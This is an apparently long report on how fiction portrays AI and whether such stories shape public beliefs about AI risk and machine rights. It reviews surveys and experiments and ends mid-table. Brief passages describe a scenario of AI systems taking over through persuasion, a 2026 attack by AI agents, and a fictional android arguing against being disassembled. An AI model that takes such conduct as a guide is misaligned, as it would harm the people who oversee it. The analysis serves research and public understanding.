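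Uprising stories often depict exploited workers, but those workers are robots. A film about ChatGPT's struggle for freedom would probably leave out the people who helped build it. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT.

Walton makes this point with a parable in which people near your home die in massacres every day, and a popular genre asks you to sympathize with the weapons. Its writers explain that the weapons in their stories are persecuted, just like the people being killed. The comparison is harsh, and unfair to writers who want readers to recognize human slavery in a robot's treatment, but Walton identifies a real problem with the metaphor. When a machine stands for workers in general, readers can overlook the workers who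 make AI possible.

Fiction can also mislead people about what language models store. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), a language model keeps the full text of every work it has received. Real models generally do not store their training texts word for word, though they can sometimes reproduce passages. As Walton points out, this makes it hard for a writer to prove that a company trained a model on a particular book. Hewitt is free to invent a different kind of machine, but many readers already believe that real models work this way, so they are unlikely to notice the invention.

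### Harm without an opponent

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his family. A facial-recognition search had matched blurry footage of a shoplifter to his old driving-licence photograph. He spent about thirty hours in custody for a theft he did not commit. The software had no intentions towards Williams, and the detectives could have checked where he was on the day of the theft.

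One of Chubb's interviewees explains why such errors spread unevenly. Many people say they don't mind facial recognition, but the police use it most on communities they already stop and search most. A story about a single confrontation can't easily convey this, because the injustice lies in the pattern of thousands of searches. In Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023), the protagonist keeps uploading pictures of petty crime in the neighbourhood to trick the police into giving the area more resources, so the reader sees how the system decides where to look.

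In negotiation stories, energy is usually something the machines want, as in *The Matrix*. Today's disputes over energy are more often between a company and its neighbours. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban homes combined, according to the Central Statistics Office. Much of that computing had nothing to do with AI, but AI adds to the demand.

Lepore told Kane that people with nowhere to live are watching vast sums go into "housing for machines". She sees the local campaigns against data centres as a sign that technology companies may already be losing power. A novelist could use these campaigns because they are political conflicts with two sides, but the machines would have no dialogue and the story might build to a vote on a planning application.

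Tests and audits also lack drama. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law largely lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether a missing audit broke the law. A missing audit would be hard to show on film, but it may have been the only chance for applicants rejected by a biased tool to find out why.

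*AI 2027* is unusual in giving much of its plot to oversight, but that oversight depends on one vote with the world at stake. Real inspectors mostly deal with deadlines, incomplete records and limits on what they may ask. METR's visit to OpenAI, for example, was short and limited in scope.

Dependence can also grow without anyone intending it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in about 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in about 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomized experiment, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. But if the tool did weaken the doctors' skill, it did so while helping them, and nobody had a reason to object on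 any particular day.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds and entertains them. When it starts to fail, they complain about odd noises in the music and then get used to them. By the time the failure is obvious, nobody understands the Machine well enough to repair it. The Machine makes no demands and has no plan, so people would gain nothing by negotiating with it.

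The stories only partly leave out disagreement within each side. Their human characters constantly quarrel about what to do with the machines, but much less about whether they want the technology for themselves. One of Chubb's interviewees, who has very poor eyesight and cannot drive, longs for self-driving cars, while their partner distrusts computers and hates the idea, and neither is wrong about what would suit them. Another interviewee asks who belongs to the "we" in "what do we want from AI?", and suspects it may be "just the five of us in a rented office in Silicon Valley".

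In these stories, the machines often agree with one another more than the humans do, although *Battlestar Galactica* has divided Cylons and *The Matrix* has rogue programs. The July agents were less orderly than most fictional ones and sometimes worked at cross purposes.

### Warnings as instructions

Lepore thinks the people who build AI have read plenty of science fiction and misunderstood it. *Rule by automation* (2026), Szalai's review of her book, quotes her accusing them of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". Her main example is Elon Musk, who has named Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as the book that influenced him most. Lepore reads the novel as an attack on imperialism and the very rich. According to *The sci-fi fantasy behind the Artificial State*, a review in The Indian Express, she suggests Musk took from it only a lesson about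 asking the right question. The same review says Google reportedly told employees to pursue ideas that sounded like science fiction.

The novelist Charles Stross made a similar complaint in a 2023 essay, later discussed on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. He argued that billionaires were trying to make the science fiction of their youth come true. Lepore adds a longer political history, from the census machines of the 1890s to the libertarian manifestos of the early internet. She objects to sensible automation turning into government by machines that private companies own, not to automation as such. Kavenna notes in *The Ghost in the Machine* that Lepore's list of wondrous artificial things includes pianos and foetal heart monitors.

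Szalai suggests that Musk may have understood the book and simply not care. If so, close reading would not help. A founder may also take a warning seriously and still build the machine, believing that someone worse will otherwise build it first. Executives' praise for novels is weak evidence that misreading them caused any particular decision. Lepore's argument is stronger as a criticism of how executives use fiction to justify what they already want to do.

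*What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying of AI that "Sci-Fi has been talking about this for a very long time." He offered this as evidence that people had always wanted the technology, but fiction about AI is often a metaphor for something else, such as slavery or loneliness, and much of it is a warning.

Lepore and Walton disagree about whether the genre itself is at fault. Lepore defends it, and Shelf Awareness' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) quotes her view that reading science fiction is "crucial" to understanding how this kind of rule arose and how it might end. Walton suspects that the genre is a poor place to think about AI. The works in this report give some support to both. Lepore is right that the criticism is there, since a careful reader of *R.U.R.* will learn a good deal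 about a company that cannot stop selling. But Data's hearing teaches even a very careful reader nothing about how a company trains a model, which supports Walton's suspicion.

### Whose stories are missing?

In "The Measure of a Man", Guinan, played by Whoopi Goldberg, steers Picard towards the comparison with slavery. Brent Spiner, a white actor, plays the android whose position prompts it. *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, argues that films, stock images and product designs overwhelmingly present intelligent machines as white. In their account, people of colour are missing altogether, even as servants, from a future in which white machines do all the work.

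Gender is a problem in how these stories portray both AI systems and their makers. Several of Chubb's interviewees objected to sexualized female androids, such as Ava in the film *Ex Machina* (2014), who has to charm a man to escape from the man who built her. For *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and two colleagues examined 142 influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020 and found that only about 8% of the AI scientists in them were women. Because the researchers chose influential films, the figure may not hold for less prominent ones.

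Chubb's interviewees also thought fear of robots was largely a Western habit, and two contrasted it with Japan, where fictional robots are more often friends. One wondered how people would feel if *WALL-E*, with its gentle rubbish-collecting robot, had come before *The Terminator*. The contrast is popular, but it is doubtful as a claim about people's attitudes. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries, about half recruited through online groups for owners and fans of a robot dog. The Japanese respondents were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive.

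Stories from outside the usual canon are interesting because they change its assumptions. In "Yat Madit" (2020), by the Ugandan writer Dilman Dila, one character trusts a governing AI because nobody can understand its language and therefore, in the character's view, manipulate it. Engineers generally regard such opacity as a danger, but someone with long experience of corrupt officials might well see it as protection. The story doesn't prove that this trust is wise, and Walton calls its assessment of such systems mixed.

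The AI in Brian K. Hudson's "Virtually Cherokee" (2023) learned in Cherokee, through storytelling with people instead of from a fixed body of text. In Walton's reading, it belongs among other nonhuman things and owes them solidarity, so it must refuse to live until the mountain and the river may live too. Data and Andrew ask humans to recognise one more kind of person, but Hudson's AI would refuse that recognition if everything else were still excluded. Walton also credits Chinese writers, including Xia Jia and Chen Qiufan, with some of the most striking engagement with real machine learning practice.

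### The case for leaving things out

No story can include everything in this section, and trying to would make it worse. Writers have to choose, and conflict between characters keeps people reading. "The Measure of a Man" would not be better with a scene about the cost of Data's electricity. Walton also acknowledges that many authors aren't trying to describe AI at all. It is odd to fault a story about colonialism for getting neural networks wrong.

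This is a good defence of any single story, but a weaker defence of fiction as a whole, because authors tend to leave out the same things when they could leave out different ones. Commercial pressure is part of the reason. Chubb and her colleagues argue that everyday stories are less sensational, and so attract less attention and advertising money. If so, asking individual novelists to be more responsible won't achieve much.

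A drama about dull software can still attract a large audience. Around ten million people watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* (2024), a British television series about accounting software that showed false shortfalls at local post offices, and about the managers whom the Post Office prosecuted as a result. Its villains were the executives and lawyers who kept insisting that the computer was right. The series' success suggests that writers can make a faulty system gripping by showing the people who defend it. The Polish clinics would be harder to dramatize because everybody there behaved well.

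Some fiction about AI has no villain or rebellion. Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) is a list in which a fictional AI passes on its experience to its successors. The human mistakes on the list include failing to ask whether an AI should be doing a task at all. Liu fits a lot of machine learning into a few pages by leaving out most of the plot, which a Hollywood studio is unlikely to accept.

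### Commissioning better stories

People find bad AI futures easier to describe than good ones, a difference that the researchers Vicsek and Pintér call the imagination gap. To make up for it, the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest asked teams from several disciplines to imagine friendly futures. Scientific American describes one entry in which a central AI distributes goods fairly and another with digital nations that have no territory. These worlds counter the gloom, but they seem to leave the question of ownership open. People who received too little would want to know who controlled the AI that distributed the goods.

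The institute also worked with Hollywood, Health & Society, which advises screenwriters, to create the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022. The contest rewards hopeful television scripts in which people use AI fairly. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally and a murder disturbs the peace. In other entries, AI advisers draw on Indigenous knowledge, or AI has moved heavy industry off the planet so that the land can recover. The XPRIZE foundation's competition, the Future Vision XPRIZE, also seeks hopeful films about technology.

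Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination has a more structured method, described in *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment* (Eschrich, Finn and Wylie, 2026). The center puts fiction writers, artists and subject experts into small teams, which usually start with an in-person workshop. The teams produce stories, pictures and essays, which the center publishes together in free books. Its principles, which address many of the complaints above, are to include many voices, give space to marginalized perspectives, look for unplanned consequences, and treat social and technical problems as inseparable. The paper's three example projects are about space exploration, solar power and nuclear waste, so they don't show how well the method would work for AI.

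The evidence that any of this works is very weak. Scientific American's account describes the contests' aims and entries but reports no measured effect on viewers or readers. Eschrich and his co-authors, who all work at the center, say they are not assessing its effectiveness or making claims about its impact on readers or policy. They argue that taking part can help people see their own work differently. This is plausible, and a before-and-after study of participants could test it. An effect on the public would be harder to establish, since few people may read a free anthology about solar power.

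Hopeful fiction can also serve as advertising. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert argue that entrepreneurs use familiar images from science fiction to turn half-formed technologies into "marketable promises", and leave out the criticism that came with those images. When Jeff Bezos introduced Amazon's delivery drones, he said they looked like science fiction but were not. If a commissioned story already lacked that criticism, a company could use it without cutting anything.

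*AI 2041* (2021) shows how this can happen within one book. Chen Qiufan wrote its stories, which deal with subjects including deepfakes, insurance algorithms and lost jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China, follows each story with an essay about the technology. Walton finds that Lee's enthusiasm repeatedly weakens the effect of Chen's more cautious fiction, because Lee assures readers that engineers will solve a problem just after the story has raised it.

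Sponsorship doesn't always spoil the work. Nancy Kress's "Machine Learning", one of the few stories that Walton praises for using the real concepts, appeared in a Microsoft-backed anthology in 2015. Whether the commission lets a character refuse the technology may matter more than who funds it. The US Department of Energy, which has to find somewhere to put spent nuclear fuel, funded Arizona State's *Our Radioactive Neighbors* (2025), but the contributors wrote about how communities decide whether to take the waste at all.

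## Do the stories change what people believe about AI risk?

Many people who have never seen *The Terminator* know roughly what happens in it, which makes its influence hard to measure. Researchers cannot compare viewers with a group that such stories have not reached. They can survey people who watch a lot of science fiction and people who watch little, but the two groups may have differed to begin with. They can also randomly assign people to see different material, which lets them identify what caused a difference between the groups, but the sessions are short and the material is usually a few headlines or pages. Long interviews show how someone uses a story when thinking about the future, but not how many people do so.

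### Heavy and light viewers

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked how often each person watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, averaging answers about developing it, publicly funding research on it, and banning it.

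Science fiction viewing by itself was almost unrelated to support. Each step up the viewing scale, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, went with 0.02 points more support at the second interview, adjusted for people's first answers, which was within the margin of error. The first interview is a better test of cultivation, because differences that build up over years of viewing should already have been present then. In that interview, each step went with 0.04 points more support, which was also too small to distinguish from zero.

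Brewer and his co-authors also asked people for the first thing that came to mind about artificial intelligence. About 11% named a work of science fiction, and 13% described a danger, such as a takeover, surveillance or lost jobs. Thirty-five people mentioned the *Terminator* films or their computer network, Skynet, while five mentioned *Star Trek*. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a work of fiction but no more likely to describe a danger. People who named a work of fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else.

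The researchers found exceptions when they considered viewing together with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, their model predicted higher support from regular viewers of science fiction (2.89) than from people who did not watch it (2.30). Among regular viewers, predicted support was lower for those who often talked about technology (1.77) than for those who never did (2.65).

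Brewer and colleagues suggest an explanation for each pattern. The news may have persuaded fans that the menacing films were exaggerated, since 55% of 114 sampled news stories from the period presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger. People may have talked mostly about the menacing films because those are more dramatic. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody recorded what people talked about. Few people had the extreme scores, since the average respondent watched science fiction only a few times a month. Adding the combinations raised the share of variation that the model explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

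This is decent evidence against the idea that watching science fiction generally turns people against AI. It is weaker evidence about beliefs on AI risk, because someone can support public funding for AI research and still think an AI takeover is possible. The question about viewing also doesn't separate stories with Data from stories with Skynet, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that comes closer to measuring what people think AI might do. It covered 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas to match the census on age, education and gender. Most were optimistic about AI, and about a third were unsure. Those who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically were more likely to see AI as a potential emotional partner or an apocalyptic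 robot than to imagine it taking jobs or carrying out surveillance.

The association was statistically significant, and it fits the complaint that films draw attention to the most dramatic dangers. But causation could easily run the other way, since someone who already expects an apocalyptic robot has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Believing that films are accurate is also different from watching many of them.

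Both surveys are American, but Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States about AI in weapons in December 2022 and January 2023. For that study, *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, they adapted four of Cave and Dihal's eight hopes and fears: dominance, uprising, alienation and gratification. Their version of uprising is more explicit than the one in *Scary Robots* because it describes a malevolent superintelligence that overthrows its creators.

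Bode and colleagues found that people in all four countries shared the ideas familiar from English-language popular culture, with some variation, and that India and Japan also had ideas of their own. Respondents knew little about the technology, leaned towards a negative view of it and mostly supported regulation. The researchers interpreted the answers instead of analysing them statistically and make no causal claim, so there is no effect size to compare with Brewer's. The negative views may not come from films, since people who had never seen a robot film could also have good reasons to dislike a weapon that chooses its own targets.

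### Reminding people of killer robots

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood images to frighten the public. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

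Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether popular films affect opinions of autonomous weapons in a 2018 study, which they summarize for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which of several popular films and franchises they had seen, including some with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. They also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons than a neutral description did.

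Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among these fans strong, but their summary gives no figure. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill.

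An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the label made no difference to support for a ban. She thinks campaigners are drawing on a fear that already exists, although the label seems to affect press coverage. If so, it could still matter by changing how often people hear about the subject.

The question order was random, so the stronger reaction among fans who got the film questions first is better evidence of cause than anything in the surveys. But the experiment only tested the effect of reminding people of films they had already seen, and a reminder may add little for someone who has known about the Terminator for thirty years. The null result therefore doesn't rule out a slow influence from the films that the reminder didn't increase. It does count against the narrower claim that campaigners can frighten the public by using a phrase from a film.

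Pictures may influence people's views of AI more than labels do. Brewer and his co-authors describe a 2021 experiment in which James Bingaman and colleagues paired descriptions of AI with images. Support for AI was lowest when a description of AI as a danger appeared with menacing images, including Skynet and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. It was highest when a description of AI as progress appeared with images of friendly robots. A news editor who illustrates a warning about AI with a Terminator may therefore strengthen the warning's effect.

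But when Obozintsev tested the same two frames, progress and danger, in a thesis, they had almost no effect on opinions about AI. Participants still referred to killer robots and threatening computers from entertainment in their comments. People can evidently use these images to talk about AI even when reading a short text about it doesn't change their minds.

### Headlines about extinction

Some critics of AI fiction worry less that it frightens people than that it distracts them. Several experts interviewed by Chubb and colleagues thought that stories about superintelligence could distract from more pressing problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim with news-style headlines.

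The researchers ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or none. One group read about existential threats, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

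Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second study, they rated separately how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. Participants in the third study rated all three. The table shows how much the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings, compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
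|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

"Uncertain" means that the result could easily be due to chance once the researchers adjust for the number of hypotheses they tested. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, so a few were likely to look significant by luck.

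The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only sign of this is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). The drop did not appear in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title and describes the results better.

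In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. Participants' ratings only partly support this. They thought immediate harms were more likely and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Some participants may not have taken the question literally, since it is odd to rate human extinction as no more serious than biased software.

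The experiments provide little evidence on whether people would read or fund anything different as a result. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so distraction could happen there even if every reader still cared about both kinds of harm. Five headlines are also much less absorbing than a film. A viewer absorbed in *The Matrix* might respond differently from someone skimming a survey, but this design cannot test that.

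### Does it matter if AI sounds like a person?

Negotiation stories present an AI system as someone with wishes and reasons. In public opinion research, the closest thing to a test of this portrayal's effect is an experiment on wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half the participants read versions that described the systems in human terms. For example, those versions said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the others referred to the mechanisms behind the models.

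The researchers recruited 900 Americans between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a comprehension test. Before and after the reading, participants answered questions about loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, AI's overall effect on society, and who is responsible when AI causes harm. The researchers compared how much the two groups' answers changed.

They used Bayes factors, which express how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. This lets researchers distinguish evidence of no effect from a failure to find one. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on twelve of thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on whether people expected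 AI to equal human teachers.

A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risk, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The results on loss of human control, the danger most central to the packet, were inconclusive, and the evidence favoured no change in overall expectations about AI replacing people at work.

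The Bayes factor makes the result on safety testing look more secure than it is. The researchers asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the change could come from the questions. The question about society avoids this problem because it was the same both times, as does the comparison between human and neutral wording, because both groups answered the same questions.

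Hou and colleagues think that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, at least within a single session. They leave open whether years of such language would have an effect. Their result is reassuring about the occasional verb in a newspaper, but we can't infer much from it about fiction, because a story like "The Measure of a Man" does far more than use the word "think". Viewers watch Data pack his belongings and argue for his own survival, and they see his friends suffer at the thought of losing him.

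These experiments used labels, pictures, headlines and articles, and asked about films participants had already seen, but none gave participants a story. In an experiment on attitudes to robots, however, psychologists showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a leading role and others a different film. The first group came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. A similar experiment could just as easily measure beliefs about AI risk.

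### Sixty students imagine the future

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pintér, 2026) provides the best evidence of how people use these stories. The researchers interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in computing. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

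Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves. Some students knew the plots only from conversation or internet jokes. One told the interviewer, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

About a third of the students used a story's title as shorthand. Asked to describe a bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to understand. Others described war against robots, machine dictatorship or people with nothing left to do. As shorthand, "the Matrix" usually means machines subjugating people, which leaves out the talks between the two sides and the truce that ends the trilogy.

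This suggests that uprising stories are easier to remember than negotiation stories, or at least easier to summarize. The American survey, in which *Terminator* came up far more often than *Star Trek*, also supports this. But Vicsek and Pintér asked for a very negative future, so a story in which both sides survive would have been a strange answer.

Few of the students thought the plots would come true. Six called science fiction completely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and most of the rest thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it. Several pointed out that a film needs conflict to attract an audience. Vicsek and Pintér compare these views with British research by Jenny Kitzinger, who found that most people did not treat films about biotechnology as forecasts.

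The students had much more trouble describing good futures. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or do dangerous work, but most gave brief or abstract descriptions. The good futures mostly resembled the present, without the social upheaval of the bad ones. By far the most common theme was an easier life, usually with smart homes and robots that cook or wash the dishes.

Vicsek and Pintér attribute this imagination gap to popular culture, which supplies many more plots for bad futures than for good ones. A person can have the gap without fearing AI. For example, a student who thinks a robot war is absurd may still find it easier to describe than a fair society that uses AI well.

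More than half the students in these interviews said the bad future was easier to describe, but the reason is less certain. Some students cited the number of films. Bad futures may be easier to describe even without films, because people agree that a massacre is bad but disagree about what a good society looks like. A simple experiment could help separate these explanations. Half the participants would read a detailed hopeful story about AI and then describe a different good future. Comparing their descriptions with the other half's would show whether a lack of plots was the obstacle.

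To close the gap, Vicsek and Pintér recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. An earlier exercise with AI experts produced detailed visions. But experts already have a lot of knowledge to draw on, so this doesn't show that the method would help students who struggled to imagine anything beyond the dishwasher.

### A danger two centuries away

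Many students thought that parts of the worst plots might be possible, but only in 100 to 200 years. Vicsek and Pintér call this temporal distancing. It lets a person take a danger seriously in principle while seeing no reason to act on it now. The researchers cite psychological research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem far away.

A student could be right that the plot of *The Terminator* is centuries away, or will never happen, but wrong to assume the same timeline for every way humans could lose control of AI. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems take over within a few years through advice, persuasion and economic growth. Someone watching for killer robots would see nothing alarming in most of its pages.

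A few students found the films so negative that they became more favourable to AI. This is a boomerang effect, in which a message pushes people away from the view it seems to promote. A few interviews can't show that the effect is common, but it is one possible reason why the average effect of science fiction in a large survey could be close to zero, since some viewers may become more afraid while others react against the films.

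ChatGPT changed where the students got their ideas about AI. In the first wave, many had used nothing more advanced than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which they did not regard as real AI, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas. Students in the second wave relied more on their own experience with chatbots and image generators, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Students in the first wave had often assumed that AI could not produce real art, but that belief had largely disappeared by the second.

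Some students thought that using the technology showed how much the films exaggerated, while others saw a fluent chatbot as a sign that the films might have a point. The two waves of interviews also involved different students, and both the technology and the news coverage changed between them. ChatGPT is therefore a likely but unproven explanation for the difference between the two groups.

### Fear or disbelief?

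Critics accuse AI fiction of spreading fear, but also of making real warnings sound like film plots. The Royal Society report makes a version of the first complaint, concluding that exaggerated fears and an emphasis on humanoid machines can affect public confidence and contribute to misinformed debate.

The evidence that fiction spreads fear is fairly weak. Young and Carpenter found greater opposition to autonomous weapons among fans, and Brewer and his co-authors found lower support for AI among fans who often talked about technology. Bingaman's study of images suggests that a frightening picture can strengthen the effect of a frightening text. But neither the large survey experiment nor the panel found a general effect of science fiction on the public, and the Budapest students were mostly skeptical of the plots they used. Fiction may give people a vivid way to express a fear without being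 its main cause.

Hardly anyone has tested whether the stories make people dismiss AI risk, so this effect is even harder to assess. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes focus groups on medical AI in which one participant, who had first learned about AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, said the films made it seem like a fantasy world. Vicsek and Pintér suggest, as an implication of their interviews, that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble science fiction, but they did not measure this.

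The headline experiments count somewhat against a strong version of this claim. If people automatically dismissed anything that sounded like a film, headlines about human extinction should not have raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause it. The Doomsday packet also had an effect. But these warnings appeared as journalism, which may have made them more believable, and an average rise could hide a minority who dismissed them.

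The two complaints may both be right, about different people or about the same person at different times. Someone could leave a film uneasy about AI and, a month later, laugh at a researcher who describes a similar danger. A survey that measures only support for AI would miss this. Researchers would have to measure both people's fear and how believable they find a particular warning, and see whether a story affects the two differently.

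The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been a good opportunity to test the stories' effect on beliefs, since news of it sounded like the start of an uprising story. But all the studies in this section finished collecting data before the attack, so it is unclear whether people who know the films were more alarmed by the news, less inclined to believe it, or more likely to misunderstand what the agents were trying to do.

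### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare the effects of negotiation stories and uprising stories. Surveys about "science fiction" as a whole cannot separate the two, and comparing fans of *Star Trek* with fans of *The Terminator* would mostly reflect who chooses to watch each.

An experiment could settle the question if its AI stories differed only in how the AI acts and how the plot ends. Writers would create an AI character with a grievance and a threat to human life, then write four versions of the same plot. The AI would bargain in two versions and use force in the other two. One version in each pair would end with the humans safe and the other with heavy losses. If the endings didn't vary this way, a difference between the effects of the bargaining and force stories might only reflect the fact that negotiations tend to end better. Four groups would each read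 one version, and a fifth would read a story of similar length with no AI in it.

The researchers would need perhaps ten plots, each in all four versions, because readers of a single plot might be responding to a particular character or a clumsy scene. They would need to assign readers to the stories at random. They should also measure how absorbed readers were, to look for signs of transportation, although they cannot randomly assign absorption.

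Questions asked after the reading should separate the kinds of AI risk that stories tend to mix together. Readers would rate the chance of misuse, accidents, misalignment and gradual loss of control, and say when they expect each. The most important question would be whether a dangerous AI system would state its demands before acting, since negotiation stories might well make people expect this. Attitudes to the rights of AI systems would need separate questions, because a reader might become both more sympathetic to a machine and more afraid of it.

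A second stage could test whether fiction makes real warnings sound fictional. After the story, everyone would read a factual account of the Hugging Face attack, with a picture of the Terminator in half the copies, and say how credible and serious it seemed. If fiction has this effect, people who had just read an uprising story should find the account less credible than the control group does, especially with the picture. If fiction spreads fear, they should find it more serious.

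Researchers should compare the spread of the answers as well as the averages. If a story makes some readers more worried about AI and others less worried, the average may not change, but the answers should be more spread out than in the control group.

Such an experiment would have to be large. The headlines about extinction shifted answers by about 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between two kinds of story might be half that. If answers typically vary by about one point around the average, researchers would need about 1,000 readers on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each side combines two versions of the story, so they would need 500 readers for each of the four versions and 500 for the control group, or 2,500 in all.

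The researchers should also question people again six months later, because an effect that fades by the next day would hardly matter to public understanding. In Brewer's survey, 62% of people took part in a second interview after about six months. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with about 4,000 readers. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study alone, although reading a whole story would take people longer than reading five headlines did.

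## Do the stories change which systems people think deserve to exist?

When Riker switches Data off in front of the court, nobody thinks Data has died, because anyone can switch him on again. He fears Maddox's plan instead, because it might destroy something that switching him back on could not restore. A viewer who takes Data's side may adopt three beliefs together: that he is conscious (he has experiences), that he has moral standing, and that nobody may shut him down for good. Fiction tends to join these beliefs, but accepting one does not require accepting the others.

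Believing that a system is conscious is different from believing that it should continue to exist. Most people think chickens are conscious and still eat them. An anaesthetist can remove a patient's awareness for an afternoon without wronging the patient, so even a being with full moral standing may have no claim to run without interruption. People can also have good reasons to keep a system going when it has no experiences, such as a hospital ventilator. In Star Trek: The Next Generation, the judge at Data's hearing rules that he may refuse to be disassembled, but does not decide whether he is conscious.

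### Imagining a world of sentient machines

*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analyses 2,401 American adults' answers to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, about half from late 2021 and the rest from spring 2023. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, repeats the survey every year or two. In the survey, sentience means the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

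The survey asked people to imagine a future in which sentient robots and AI systems were widespread. It left the details to them and did not give them a story to read. They then answered six questions about that world on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

| To what extent, in this future... | Average answer | Change per step of exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| do people use AI systems as research subjects? | 3.43 | +0.10 |
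| do people exploit them for their labour? | 3.25 | +0.05, uncertain |
| is it important to reduce the share of unhappy ones? | 3.05 | +0.04, uncertain |
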